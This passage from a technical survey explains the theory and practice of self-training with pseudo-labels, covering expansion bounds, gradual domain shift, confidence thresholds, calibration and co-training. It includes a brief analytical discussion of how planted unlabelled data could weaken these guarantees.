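The proof is easiest to follow for a perfectly consistent student. Suppose it repeats a large set of the teacher's mistakes. By expansion, that set has even more correctly labelled neighbours, and consistency forces the student to get them wrong too. The student then disagrees with more of the teacher's labels than it would by correcting the mistakes, so it can't be the best student. The best student's repeated mistakes therefore make up at most Err(teacher)/(c − 1) of the data. A similar limit applies to its new mistakes, which gives the factor of 2.

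For a teacher that is wrong on 10% of every class, the bound on the student's error is as follows:

| Expansion factor c | μ = 0 | μ = 1% | μ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 8.0% | 10.8% | 13.6% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 9.3% | 12.0% |
| 6 | 4.0% | 6.4% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 4.4% | 6.7% |

The theorem guarantees that the student improves on the teacher when μ is below (c − 3)/(2c) times the teacher's error. For a teacher error of 10%, this threshold is 1.25% for c = 4 and 2.5% for c = 6. Above the threshold, the student may still improve, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

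A teacher can have high overall accuracy and still fail the conditions, because ā refers to the worst class. Suppose its error is 4% over ten equally common classes. If all its mistakes fall on one class, its error on that class is 40%, which is too high to meet the requirement. FixMatch's tendency to label ships as planes is an example of such uneven error.

The theory also gives a reason to use strong alterations, which enlarge each neighbourhood and so raise c. But alterations that are too strong make cats and dogs neighbours, which raises μ. Wei and colleagues acknowledge in a Stanford AI Lab blog post that the analysis may fail when a class consists of loosely connected subclasses. The snowy cats are one such subclass.

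### How realistic the conditions are

Nobody can list all possible photographs, so Wei and colleagues tested expansion on BigGAN, a network that generates images. They trained a classifier on generated images of ten broad classes, such as dogs and trucks, and it reached 93.74% accuracy. Starting from each of 200 further images per class, they searched for a nearly identical image that the classifier got wrong. They found one for 20% of the starting images, with an average difference of 0.024 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier got 6.26% of the data wrong, so the neighbourhood of its mistakes was about 3.2 times as large as the set of mistakes.

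That is only just above the required 3, and it describes the mistakes as a whole, whereas the condition applies to every subset. Self-training with a consistency penalty then raised accuracy to 95.69%. It also corrected about two thirds of a selection of the misclassified images from the search, and it corrected those closest to their starting image more often. This supports the proposed mechanism, but the search could only find mistakes that had a close neighbour, so it cannot be used to estimate how many mistakes are in isolated clumps.

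A second experiment used single runs to measure the effects of the pseudo-labels and the consistency penalty separately. The teacher, a network trained on MNIST digits, correctly classified 57.3% of MNIST-M, which shows the same digits on coloured backgrounds. Pseudo-labels raised this to 60.7%, and adding the consistency penalty raised it to 79.8%. The teacher's error of 42.7% was well above one third, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient for improvement but not necessary. The gains were smaller when the target was photographs of house numbers. The teacher got only 35.8% of these right, pseudo-labels raised this to 38.3%, and adding the penalty raised it to 41.7%.

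Later theorems keep much of this structure. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) extends the result to errors that are weighted differently and still needs an expansion factor above 3. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) give a new bound that also depends on what the student can learn, and they show how to check their version of expansion on a finite sample. Their student corrects its teacher when it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors. Kamabattula and colleagues found that a network fits network-made errors as early as correct labels, which suggests that this condition is hard to rely on.

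### Repeated rounds

If the conditions held in every round, the errors would keep shrinking. With c = 6 and μ = 0.5%, a teacher's error of 10% would fall to at most 5.2% after one round and 3.3% after two, then level off near 2%. In practice, errors do not always fall this steadily. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) analyses linear regression and splits the error into two parts. The random part, inherited from noise in the original labels, falls with each round, but the systematic part rises because later rounds use only pseudo-labels and gradually lose the original signal. Early rounds can therefore reduce the total error while later ones increase it.

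The amount of training in each round also matters. *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) tested this on speech with labels for emotion and for which words a speaker stresses. When 1% of the stress data was labelled and the student made 50 passes over the data between relabellings, the F1 score of the pseudo-labels (which combines precision and recall) fell from about 0.45 to 0.24. Ten passes gave the steadiest results. Long training probably lets the student fit the teacher's labels exactly, including the mistakes.

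Some guarantees assume that self-training does not amplify its own errors. For example, the bound in *Keep It on a Leash* (2025) improves as training adds pseudo-labelled examples, provided that the pseudo-label error rate falls or stays constant.

### Following a gradual shift

So far the teacher and student have worked with the same kind of data, but in deployment data often changes over time, and a once-accurate classifier becomes outdated. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) studies a model that starts with labelled data and then receives a series of unlabelled batches, each slightly different from the last. The model labels each new batch and retrains on those labels.

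Suppose two clusters of points start on either side of a straight boundary and slowly rotate about the centre. After a small rotation, the old boundary still classifies nearly every point correctly, so nearly all the pseudo-labels are right and retraining turns the boundary to match. After half a turn with no retraining, each cluster occupies the other's old position and the old boundary misclassifies every point. Self-training at that stage would reinforce the wrong labels, because the clusters are as cleanly separated as before.

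The formal result concerns linear classifiers whose weights have a length of at most R, so the target margin between the boundary and the data is 1/R. Let ρ be the Wasserstein-infinity distance between one batch's distribution and the next, which is the farthest that any point must move, within its own class, to turn one into the other. The result requires ρ to be smaller than the margin and the proportions of the two classes to stay fixed. Kumar and colleagues use the ramp loss, which is 0 for points beyond the margin on the correct side, 1 for points on the wrong side, and between 0 and 1 for points on the correct side but within the margin.

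If the old model has an average loss L, it mislabels at most a share e = L/(1 − ρR) of the new batch. Let α* be the loss of the best possible classifier on the new data. Scored against the pseudo-labels, that classifier has a loss of at most α* + e, since each wrong label costs at most 1. The retrained model fits the pseudo-labels at least as well. Scored against the true labels, its loss can be higher by another e. With unlimited unlabelled data, one step therefore gives

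L(new) ≤ 2/(1 − ρR) · L(old) + α*

Repeating the argument over T steps, and writing β for 2/(1 − ρR), Kumar and colleagues obtain

L(final) ≤ β^(T+1) · L(start)

and finite batches add a term that shrinks with the square root of the batch size. If each shift is a fifth of the margin, β is 2.5. A starting loss of 0.1% then gives a bound of 3.9% after three steps and 24% after five, and after seven the bound exceeds 100% and is useless.

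Smaller steps don't always give a better bound, because β stays above 2 however small the shift. If the data must move 1.6 margins in total, the theorem can't cover the shift in one step. Under the bound, the starting loss can grow by a factor of 1,000 over two steps, about 410 over four, and about 3,800 over eight.

Kumar and colleagues show that the exponential growth can occur in practice as well as in the bound, by constructing a series of shifts in which the loss doubles every two steps, even with unlimited data, until it reaches one half. Without any shift, their bound grows in proportion to the number of steps, though self-training can still double the loss in one step. Their analysis assumes a clean boundary at each step but not expansion, so it cannot rely on correct neighbours to outweigh the mistakes. Under the stronger assumption that each class is a round bell curve, a model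 that starts near the best classifier tracks it at every step, given unlimited data and small enough shifts.

Their experiments fit the theory. They trained a network to tell male from female students in American school portraits from 1905 to 1935 and tested it on portraits from 1969 to 1973. The table compares this with MNIST digits that rotate by up to 60 degrees:

| Method | Rotating digits | Portraits |
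|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the final data only | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data at once | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Self-training in order of time or angle | 87.9% | 83.8% |

### Regularisation and hard labels

Regularisation is any restriction on how freely a model can fit its training data. In ordinary learning it matters less as data grows, but self-training needs it even with unlimited data. A model's predictions already match its own hard labels, so without a limit on its weights it can reduce the loss by scaling them all up, which raises its confidence but leaves its decision boundary in place. A limit on the weights forces the model to move the boundary away from the data instead, which lets it follow shifts in the data.

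Hard labels matter because a model has nothing to learn from its own soft labels, as the gradient calculation showed. On rotating digits, gradual self-training with hard labels and regularisation reached 83.8% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 45.8% without regularisation and to 44.1% with soft labels. In a separate test with 2,000 images per step, accuracy was 93.1% with regularisation and 55.7% without it. With 20,000 images per step, it was 87.4% and 55.1%, so more data did not replace regularisation. On the portraits, soft labels reduced accuracy far less, from 82.6% to 80.1%. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022), a later analysis of the same algorithm, treats hard labelling as an optional change to the loss.

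### When an attacker chooses the data

Both theorems take the unlabelled data as given. An attacker who adds to this data can violate the theorems' conditions or exploit errors that the bounds allow.

Expansion fails if an attacker plants a small clump of inputs that the teacher mislabels and that resemble nothing else in their class. The clump's neighbourhood contains only the clump itself, so its expansion factor is 1. Wei and colleagues also prove a version of their result that ignores sets smaller than a share q of the data, though this raises the error bound by up to 2q. If q is 0.1%, the bound on average error rises by at most 0.2 percentage points, but the planted clump can stay mislabelled.

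An attacker can weaken separation by placing inputs in the gap between classes, close to the true boundary, where each counts towards μ. With c = 4 and a 10% teacher error, the theorem no longer guarantees improvement once such inputs make up just over 1.25% of the data. Far fewer may be enough to carry a wrong label across the gap to one chosen input. The theorem cannot rule this out, because it limits only the average error. An error of 1% on a million inputs means 10,000 are wrong, and the attacker's target could be one of them.

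Kumar and colleagues' bound covers every direction of shift, so an attacker who moves the data slowly, keeps the classes separable and leaves their proportions alone cannot push the loss above it. But he can choose the worst sequence of shifts, and by their construction a loss of 1% could reach 32% after twelve steps.

Planted points need not move slowly. Since ρ is the farthest any point must travel, even a tiny share of distant points raises ρ above the margin. Kumar and colleagues showed the effect by replacing unrotated digits with fully rotated ones, 5% at a time. Each batch had nearly the same composition as the last, but gradual self-training reached only 33.5% accuracy, about the same as skipping the intermediate batches.

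Extending Kumar and colleagues' argument gives a rough limit on the damage from planted points when the genuine data still shifts slowly. With the ramp loss, a planted share s can raise the new model's loss on genuine data by at most s/(1 − s) per step, wherever the points lie. A share of 0.1% at every step adds about 0.1 percentage points each time, but each later step can multiply the earlier additions by β. If β is 2.5, the total after five steps could reach 6.4 points. The limit requires a loss that no single point can dominate. Kumar and colleagues give an example where the hinge loss, which has no upper limit (nor does cross-entropy), leads to a model that gets every input wrong.

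In malware detection, adversaries drive the shift by disguising their programs to avoid detection. Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025), in *ADAPT*, apply the gradual-shift bound to this problem, with a larger ρ for malware than for harmless files. If malware moves 0.6 of the margin and harmless files 0.1, the limits on their error rates are 2.5 and 1.1 times their earlier losses, which fits the tendency of outdated detectors to miss malware more often than they raise false alarms. They describe the repeated bound as an exponential improvement over adapting directly, but its exponential factor makes the permitted error grow. They also argue that discarding uncertain predictions lowers the error. This helps with files near the boundary, but not with malware designed so that the model confidently classifies it as harmless.

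There seems to be little theory about self-training on unlabelled data that an attacker has chosen. The overview of self-training guarantees in *Black-Box Assisted Regression* (2026) cites work on shifts in the data or in its subpopulations, not on planted inputs. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) combines unlabelled data with an adversary, but the adversary alters the inputs to be classified and does not plant training examples. Work on contaminated or badly labelled data is closer to the problem. According to *C-Score* (2026), when unlabelled data comes from outside the target distribution, confidence may no longer indicate whether a pseudo-label is right, and the training signal can be systematically misleading. *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026) relies on a small set of clean labels to stop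 errors from growing. An attacker who supplies only unlabelled inputs cannot alter those labels directly.

The closest match is *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025), which presents a defence against backdoors in semi-supervised learning and bounds how far the trained classifier can fall short of one trained on true labels. The bound takes the largest pseudo-label error as given, so it does not limit how large an attacker can make that error.

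## Confidence thresholds and what they let through

A bound that takes the pseudo-label errors as given is useful only if something keeps those errors low. Most self-training systems use a confidence threshold for this. Raising the threshold removes more wrong labels, but it also removes correct ones, and it still lets through any wrong label whose confidence is above the threshold.

### Quantity and accuracy

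An invented example has 40 seed labels and 10,000 unlabelled inputs. A strict threshold accepts 6,000 predictions, with 4% wrong, and a looser one accepts 8,000, with 9% wrong.

| | Strict | Looser | Added by loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 6,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Correct | 5,760 | 7,280 | 1,520 |
| Wrong | 240 | 720 | 480 |
| Error rate | 4% | 9% | 24% |

Loosening the threshold triples the number of errors, and nearly a quarter of the labels this adds are wrong. Wrong labels outnumber seed labels by six to one under the strict threshold and by eighteen to one under the looser one. FixMatch offsets this imbalance by repeating the seed labels. A training step with 64 labelled and 448 unlabelled images would include about 11 wrong pseudo-labels under the strict threshold and 32 under the looser one. But the 64 labelled images are repeats of the same 40, and they only help with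 errors on similar inputs.

The error counts alone don't show which threshold is better, because 480 scattered errors are easier to correct than 480 clustered ones.

*CoVar* (Liu, He and Liu, 2026) measured the trade-off on PASCAL VOC, a benchmark for semantic segmentation, where the model assigns a class to every pixel. Raising the threshold made the accepted labels more accurate but sharply reduced their number. Early in training, a fixed threshold accepted few labels, and these were very accurate. It gradually accepted more as training continued, and the accuracy of the accepted labels fell.

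### Why a fixed threshold weakens during training

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *FreeMatch*, explain this change with a one-dimensional model. Inputs from two equally common classes follow two bell curves, and the classifier puts its boundary at the midpoint m between their centres. Its confidence in the right-hand class is

s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(x − m)))

where β grows as the model becomes more confident. The boundary does not depend on β. A threshold τ accepts an input if it lies more than ln(τ/(1 − τ))/β from the midpoint, which for τ = 0.95 is 2.94/β. If the centres are at −1 and 1 and both curves have a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 0.95 has these effects:

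| β | Inputs accepted | Wrong among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 32.5% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 64.5% | 6.4% |
| 10 | 85.8% | 11.4% |

Without any threshold, 15.9% of the labels would be wrong. Changing β changes the classifier's confidence but not the class it assigns to each input. At β = 1 the threshold discards nearly all the data, and at β = 10 it lets through about 62% of the errors. Wang and colleagues conclude that the threshold should start low and rise with the model's confidence. They also show that if one class is more spread out than the other, a single threshold gives the two classes unequal numbers of pseudo-labels, and that the imbalance grows as the threshold rises.

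### FlexMatch

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FlexMatch*, gave each class its own threshold. Their method first counts σ(c), the number of unlabelled images that the model assigns to class c with a confidence above 0.95. It then computes

r(c) = σ(c) / (largest σ of any class)

threshold for c = 0.95 · r(c) / (2 − r(c))

The method treats a low count as a sign that the model has not yet learned the class well. Suppose the model confidently labels 4,000 images "plane", the largest count for any class, and 2,000 "ship". Then r is 1 for planes, so their threshold stays at 0.95, and r is 0.5 for ships. A proportional rule would set the ship threshold at 0.475, but the curved formula lowers it to 0.317. The model can then train on "ship" as the answer for an image even when it gives other classes 68% of the probability.

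The thresholds are lower still at the start of training, because FlexMatch divides by the number of images without a confident label whenever that number exceeds the largest σ. If 2,000 of 50,000 images are confidently labelled and 500 of those are in the leading class, that class's threshold is about 0.005. With ten classes, the top probability is always at least 0.1, so FlexMatch accepts every prediction at this stage.

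Despite these low thresholds, FlexMatch did better than FixMatch on several hard tasks with few labels. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, the error fell from 46.42% to 39.94%, and FlexMatch matched FixMatch's final accuracy in less than a fifth of the training time. On STL-10 with 40 labels, the error fell from 35.97% to 29.15%. There was no gain on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, where the error was 4.86% with FixMatch and 4.98% with FlexMatch. When Zhang and colleagues added the same rule to plain pseudo-labelling, the error on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels fell only from 74.61% to 73.74%. Flexible thresholds therefore seem to depend on consistency training for most of their benefit.

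On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, FlexMatch did worse than FixMatch. The error rose from 3.81% to 8.19% with 40 labels, and from 1.96% to 6.72% with 1,000 labels. This is probably because some digits are rarer than others in SVHN. Even when the model classifies a rare digit accurately, it makes few confident predictions of that digit, so FlexMatch lowers the digit's threshold unnecessarily.

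### FreeMatch

FreeMatch has no preset threshold. It starts at 1/C for C classes and follows a running average of the model's confidence:

τₜ = λ τₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ) · (average confidence on the current unlabelled batch)

threshold for c = τₜ · p̃ₜ(c) / (largest p̃ₜ of any class)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the average changes, and p̃ₜ(c) is a running average of the probability the model gives class c. Suppose τₜ is 0.80, and planes have the largest average, 0.12, while ships have 0.09. The threshold is then 0.80 for planes and 0.60 for ships. Another loss term encourages varied predictions so that the model does not settle on a few classes early on. *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes the rising threshold as a way to speed up learning at first and reduce confirmation bias later.

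Wang and colleagues report that FreeMatch's error rate was lower than FlexMatch's by 5.78 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with one label per class, 13.59 points on STL-10 with four per class, and 1.28 points on ImageNet with 100 per class. But FreeMatch's threshold follows the model's confidence rather than its accuracy, so if the model grows more confident in both right and wrong answers, the threshold rises without separating them.

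### Weights and uncertainty

*SoftMatch* (2023) replaces the cut-off with a weight. Let m and s be running estimates of the mean and standard deviation of the model's confidence. A prediction with confidence c gets full weight if c is at least m, and otherwise

weight = exp(−(c − m)² / (2s²))

With m = 0.80 and s = 0.10, the weight is 0.61 at a confidence of 0.70, 0.14 at 0.60 and 0.01 at 0.50. Early in training, the average weight is at least half the maximum, so training does not waste most of the data. In the invented example, giving the 2,000 extra labels half weight would make their 480 errors count as 240 and their 1,520 correct labels as 760. But predictions at 0.81 and 0.99 get the same weight, whether they are right or wrong.

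Rizve, Duarte and colleagues (2021), in *In Defense of Pseudo-Labeling*, added a second test. Their method runs the same input through the network several times with dropout still active and measures how much the probabilities vary. Write p̄(c) for the average probability of class c over these runs and u(c) for its standard deviation. The method then accepts two kinds of label:

- positive ("this is c") if p̄(c) ≥ τₚ and u(c) ≤ κₚ
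- negative ("this is not c") if p̄(c) ≤ τₙ and u(c) ≤ κₙ

Suppose the confidence threshold τₚ is 0.7 and the uncertainty threshold κₚ is 0.05. Two images that both average 0.80 for "cat" pass the confidence test. If the runs range from 0.78 to 0.82 for the first image and from 0.55 to 0.99 for the second, only the first gets a positive label. Negative labels make use of images the model is undecided about. An image with probabilities of 0.48 for cat, 0.47 for dog, 0.03 for fox and 0.02 for horse cannot get a positive label, but it can be labelled "not a fox" and "not a horse". The loss for a negative label on class c is −ln(1 − p(c)), and minimising it lowers the probability of c without requiring a choice between the other classes. Negative labels are also less likely to be wrong. With ten classes, a random negative label is wrong one time in ten, while a random positive label is wrong nine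 times in ten.

According to *An Uncertainty-Aware Pseudo-Label Selection Framework using Regularized Conformal Prediction* (2023), Rizve and colleagues blamed the weak results of ordinary pseudo-labelling on networks whose confidence does not match their accuracy. For text recognition, *Seq-UPS* (2022) accepts a predicted label only if its uncertainty falls below a set level.

When the output is a number, such as a person's age, there is no class probability to compare with a threshold. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Regression with Heteroscedastic Pseudo-Labels*, train a small second network to estimate the error variance σ² of each pseudo-label. For a pseudo-label ŷ and a prediction f, the loss is

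(ŷ − f)² / σ² + ln σ²

If the pseudo-label is 30 and the prediction is 36, the loss is 36 when σ² is 1 and about 4.6 when σ² is 36. A high variance therefore greatly reduces the label's effect on the main network. The second network learns to estimate the variance from whether the main network does better on a separate batch of truly labelled examples after a step on the pseudo-labels. These examples provide outside evidence, but they only expose errors that affect accuracy on them, so a wrong label that changes the prediction for one unusual input could go undetected.

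### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of its predictions with a confidence of 0.9 are right. With a threshold of 0.95, on average at most 5% of a calibrated model's accepted labels are wrong. In the two-curve model, the classifier with β = 2 is exactly calibrated, and 2.1% of its accepted labels are wrong. At β = 10 every accepted label still has a confidence of at least 0.95, but 11.4% are wrong.

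The standard fix is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a number T. The designer chooses T to make confidence match accuracy on held-out labelled data. With two classes and T = 2, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.81, and only predictions that started above 0.997 still pass a threshold of 0.95. This is equivalent to raising the threshold when there are two classes, so it cannot separate a right prediction from a wrong one with the same confidence.

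Semi-supervised learning rarely leaves enough labels for this repair. Holding back all 40 labels in the invented example to check an accuracy of 95% would leave none for training, and the margin of error would still be about 7 percentage points either way. Liu and Liu (2025) found in *When Confidence Fails* that right and wrong predictions overlap heavily at high confidence in segmentation, and they say the problem gets worse when labelled data is scarce.

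Calibration can also fail when the data changes. Suppose the centre of the left-hand class in the two-curve model moves from −1 to 0 while the calibrated classifier stays the same. The classifier is then wrong about 18% of the inputs it assigns to the right-hand class with at least 0.95 confidence. *In all LikelihoodS* (2023) gives three reasons not to select pseudo-labels using a single fitted model: the choice of model, the accumulation of errors and this kind of change in the inputs.

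The shift is more extreme when the unlabelled data contains inputs from outside the known classes. A classifier must still divide its probability among those classes and can be very confident in one of them. *Diversify and Conquer* (Kong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) warns that if a model initially misclassifies such inputs with high confidence, training reinforces the mistake and the model keeps misclassifying similar inputs.

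Self-training can also ruin calibration when the data stays the same. In the earlier worked example, the model's confidence in a wrong prediction rose from 0.60 to more than 0.95 after nineteen steps on its own pseudo-label, without any new evidence that the prediction was right. A calibration test from before those steps would no longer apply. Testing again on the seed labels would not help much, because the model has trained on them too and probably gets them right with high confidence. Once the wrong predictions are confident, a threshold can't stop a collapse like the one Martí i Rabadán and colleagues observed.

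### Looking beyond the highest probability

Two predictions can have the same confidence but distribute the remaining probability differently. Liu and colleagues use this difference in CoVar. For a confidence p and K classes, the other classes have an average probability of μ = (1 − p)/(K − 1). The residual-class variance v is the average of (pₖ − μ)² over those classes. From an approximation to the cross-entropy loss, they derive a score in which lower values mean a more reliable label:

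−ln p + (K − 1)² / (2(1 − p)) · v

With ten classes and a confidence of 0.91, the score is 0.09 if the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other nine classes. If it all goes to one other class, v is 0.0008 and the score rises to 0.45. CoVar uses the two terms of the score to sort predictions into a more and a less reliable group, then weights each prediction by how well it fits the more reliable group. Liu and Liu had proposed the same criterion in 2025.

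Liu and colleagues compared error rates, in per cent, with four labels per class. They added CoVar to SimPLE, an older semi-supervised method:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 8.27 | 53.43 | 3.62 | 40.74 |
| FlexMatch | 5.14 | 50.09 | 3.43 | 22.19 |
| SoftMatch | 5.13 | 49.58 | 2.92 | 22.40 |
| FreeMatch | 4.90 | 49.18 | 3.75 | 26.52 |
| SimPLE | 5.89 | 50.62 | 3.83 | 41.56 |
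| SimPLE with CoVar | 4.81 | 47.49 | 2.34 | 22.12 |

CoVar clearly improves on SimPLE, but its lead over the best rival on CIFAR-10 is smaller than the spread between runs. The classification tests also kept SimPLE's thresholds, so they don't show that CoVar works without one. The ranking of the older methods is also unstable. In this table, FreeMatch does worse than FlexMatch on STL-10, where Wang and colleagues reported a gain of 13.59 points, and FlexMatch's large loss on SVHN is absent.

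CoVar is least useful against the most confident errors. The multiplier of v grows with confidence, but less probability remains for a rival class. With ten classes, the penalty is at most 4(1 − p), which is 0.36 at a confidence of 0.91 and only 0.004 at 0.999. A nearly certain wrong label therefore gets almost the same score as a nearly certain right one.

Jiang and colleagues studied which images a confidence threshold rejects. They stopped FixMatch halfway through training on CIFAR-100 with 200 labels. For each image, they divided the distance to the centre of its true class by the distance to the nearest other class centre, so a ratio of 1 is roughly at the class boundary. The median ratio was 0.985 for rejected images and 0.425 for accepted ones, so the threshold mostly rejected images near the boundaries, where the model had the most to learn.

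Lowering FlexMatch's base threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 raised accuracy on a fixed set of boundary images only from 33.28% to 34.15%, and overall accuracy fell slightly. The study's own module instead trains a second network to propose corrected soft labels for rejected images and to select the most useful ones. It raised accuracy on the boundary images to 46.08% and reduced the average error across 30 combinations of method and dataset by 1.49 percentage points.

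The rejected images' labels had to be corrected before the images were reused. With RegMixMatch, one of the five base methods, reusing the images with their original labels raised the error from 39.55% to 44.51%, so many of those labels were evidently wrong. However, the second network is trained on the seed labels and on high-confidence pseudo-labels, which are assumed to be reliable, so confident errors could make its corrections wrong too.

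### Confident errors and the cost of an attack

A threshold filters out low-confidence errors but lets through high-confidence ones. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) points out that pseudo-labelling with a threshold only sharpens predictions that are already confident, and can give wrong results when those predictions are bad.

An attacker with a copy of the model, or a similar one trained on similar data, can test many inputs and submit only those that the model misclassifies with confidence above the threshold. A threshold that removes most accidental errors may then remove none of the attacker's inputs. Some attacks on test-time adaptation use inputs with low-entropy predictions for this reason.

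Thresholds still make poisoning harder. With two classes and no threshold, an input gets the wrong label as soon as the wrong class's logit exceeds the correct one's. With a threshold of 0.95, the gap must be at least 2.94, so the attacker has to change the input more or search longer for a suitable one. The attacker also has to estimate the victim model's confidence and, with only a substitute model to work from, aim above the threshold to allow for error.

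In FixMatch, a planted input must keep passing the confidence threshold while the parameters change and random flips and shifts alter the copy that the model labels. If it passes only half the time, the attacker may need about twice as many inputs for the same effect. A confident input can also have less influence at each step. When the model trains on the same copy it labelled, a hard-label step changes z by 0.40 at a confidence of 0.60 but by only 0.05 at 0.95. FixMatch reduces this protection by training on a strongly altered copy, on which the model is often less confident.

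Flexible thresholds can give back part of this advantage. In the FlexMatch example, an attacker who wants a false "ship" label needs a confidence of just over 0.317. If he also plants 4,000 images that the model confidently labels "plane", the largest count doubles to 8,000 and the threshold for ships falls to 0.136. In FreeMatch, he could lower the threshold by planting inputs on which the model is unsure. If genuine inputs have an average confidence of 0.90 and one input in ten is planted with a confidence of 0.10, the average falls to 0.82. The malware detector ADAPT also sets its thresholds by class. An attacker cannot move a fixed threshold this way, but a fixed threshold rejects more genuine data that the model could have learned from.

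## Checking a pseudo-label against other views and other models

A self-training system can get a second answer and keep a pseudo-label only if the two agree, rather than relying on the model's confidence. This check is meant to keep wrong labels out of training, whereas mixup limits how certain a network becomes about them. The check works well when the two answers tend to be wrong on different inputs.

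### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose two checkers, A and B, sort inputs into two classes, and each is wrong on 10% of them. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of inputs and both are wrong on 1%. So they agree on 82% of inputs, and about 1.2% of the labels they agree on are wrong.

If the errors have a correlation r and each checker has an error rate e, then

P(both wrong) = e² + r · e(1 − e)

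P(both right) = (1 − e)² + r · e(1 − e)

For 10,000 inputs and an error rate of 10%, this gives:

| Correlation r | Agreed labels | Wrong among them | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,200 | 100 | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 8,560 | 280 | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 9,100 | 550 | 6.0% |
| 0.8 | 9,640 | 820 | 8.5% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10.0% |

At a correlation of 0.8, B is also wrong on 82% of the inputs that A gets wrong. The check removes only 180 of A's 1,000 errors and also discards 180 correct labels. A much less accurate checker would leave a smaller share of wrong labels if its errors were independent of A's. If B were wrong 40% of the time but independently of A, 6.9% of the agreed labels would be wrong, though A and B would agree on only 58% of inputs.

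With more than two classes, two wrong checkers agree only if they choose the same wrong class. If there are ten classes and each checker is wrong 10% of the time, with independent errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, only 0.14% of agreed labels are wrong. But if both checkers mistake ships only for planes, they agree whenever both get a ship wrong, however many other classes there are.

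Checkers that are kept separate can still make correlated errors. Suppose one input in eight is hard, and two checkers are each wrong on 80% of the hard inputs, independently of each other, and never wrong on the rest. Each checker then has an overall error rate of 10%, but both are wrong on 8% of all inputs, and 8.3% of the labels they agree on are wrong. Their errors have a correlation of 0.78, entirely because the same inputs are hard for both.

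### Altered copies of one input

The easiest way to check a pseudo-label is to run the same model on another altered copy of the input. The two answers mostly differ near a class boundary, where a flip or a small shift can change the prediction. A model that mistakes tabby cats in snow for foxes will probably make the same mistake on the mirror image, because the snow is still there. Voting among a language model's samples has a similar limit, because the same parameters produce every answer.

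FixMatch uses a second copy of each input to train the model rather than to accept or reject a label. Consistency training makes the predictions for the two copies match, whether they are right or wrong, so agreement later in training is weaker evidence that a label is correct than it was at the start.

A second copy is more useful if it differs substantially from the first. Yao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *CLS*, compared several methods on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels. The Π-model, an early method that trains for matching predictions on two altered copies, reached 46.24% accuracy. A network trained only on strongly altered versions of the labelled images reached 60.78%. Unsupervised data augmentation (UDA), which trains for agreement between lightly and strongly altered copies, reached 91.10%, so the strong alterations alone don't explain its result. Sohn and colleagues' experiment also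 supports making the copies differ, since FixMatch collapsed when both had only light alterations.

### Co-training

Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, took the second answer from a different source of information. Co-training divides the description of each example into two views. For a web page, one view is the words on the page, and the other is the words in links that point to it. One classifier trains on each view. In every round, both add their most confident labels to a shared training set, so each classifier learns from the other's labels.

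The theory behind the method makes two assumptions. Each view must be enough to identify the class, given enough labelled data. The views must also be conditionally independent, which means that among pages of one class, the words on a page give no information about the words in its links. For views x₁ and x₂ and a true class y,

P(x₁ | x₂, y) = P(x₁ | y)

Under these assumptions, Blum and Mitchell proved that unlabelled data alone can improve a weak initial classifier to any desired accuracy, as long as the class is learnable from randomly mislabelled examples. The proof shows that the page classifier's mistakes look random to the link classifier. Let p be the share of pages that are course home pages, c the share that the page classifier calls course pages, and q the share of those that it gets right. The classifier then flags

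- qc/p of the real course pages
- (1 − q)c/(1 − p) of the other pages

and, because the views are independent, these rates are the same whatever the links contain. Suppose that 22% of pages are course pages, and that a rule flags the 10% of pages containing the word "handouts" and is right about 60% of them. It flags 27% of course pages and 5% of the others. It misses most course pages, but a page whose links are typical of a course page is still about five times as likely to carry the flag. With enough pages, the link classifier can learn from that difference. Conditional independence thus turns a model's systematic errors into random noise, which learning can average out.

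Blum and Mitchell doubted that real pages meet this condition. If they did, only four ways of labelling the pages would be compatible with the data: the correct one, its exact reverse, and the two that put every page in one class. A slight initial hint would then be enough to find the correct labelling, which seems implausibly easy for real data. At the opposite extreme, if the two views are always identical, the second may add nothing.

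They tested the method on 1,051 pages from four computer science departments, of which 22% were course home pages. They started with three labelled course pages and nine others, and ran 30 rounds. In each round, each classifier labelled one page as a course page and three as something else, choosing from a pool of 75. The table shows error rates, in per cent, averaged over five random splits of the data:

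| Training | Page words | Link words | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 labelled pages only | 12.9 | 12.4 | 11.1 |
| Co-training | 6.2 | 11.6 | 5.0 |

The link classifier improved little. Blum and Mitchell suggest this may be because links contain few words. They did not run a comparison in which one classifier trained on its own labels, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the second view.

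### Two networks that label for each other

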